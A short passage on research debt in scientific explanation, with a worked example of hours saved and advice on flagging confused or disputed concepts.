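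An explanation that leads people to drop an idea can still reduce research debt. Suppose 50 researchers would each spend 40 hours on a paper before seeing that its concept doesn't help with their problem. If an explanation that took 100 hours to write lets each of them see this in 10 hours, the field saves 50 × (40 − 10) − 100 = 1,400 hours, even though none of them uses the concept.

A confused idea is harder to deal with, because the person explaining it may tidy it up without noticing. Her readers would then sort cases consistently under her definition but fail to predict the author's answers. Her version may be better, but she should say where it differs from the original, or her readers will misunderstand anyone who uses the term in the author's sense.

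Experts who know the source well sometimes can't agree on which cases a concept covers, even after careful reading and discussion. The concept itself may then be unclear, and anyone explaining it should tell readers so. Otherwise, newcomers may spend weeks looking for a definition that the experts don't have.
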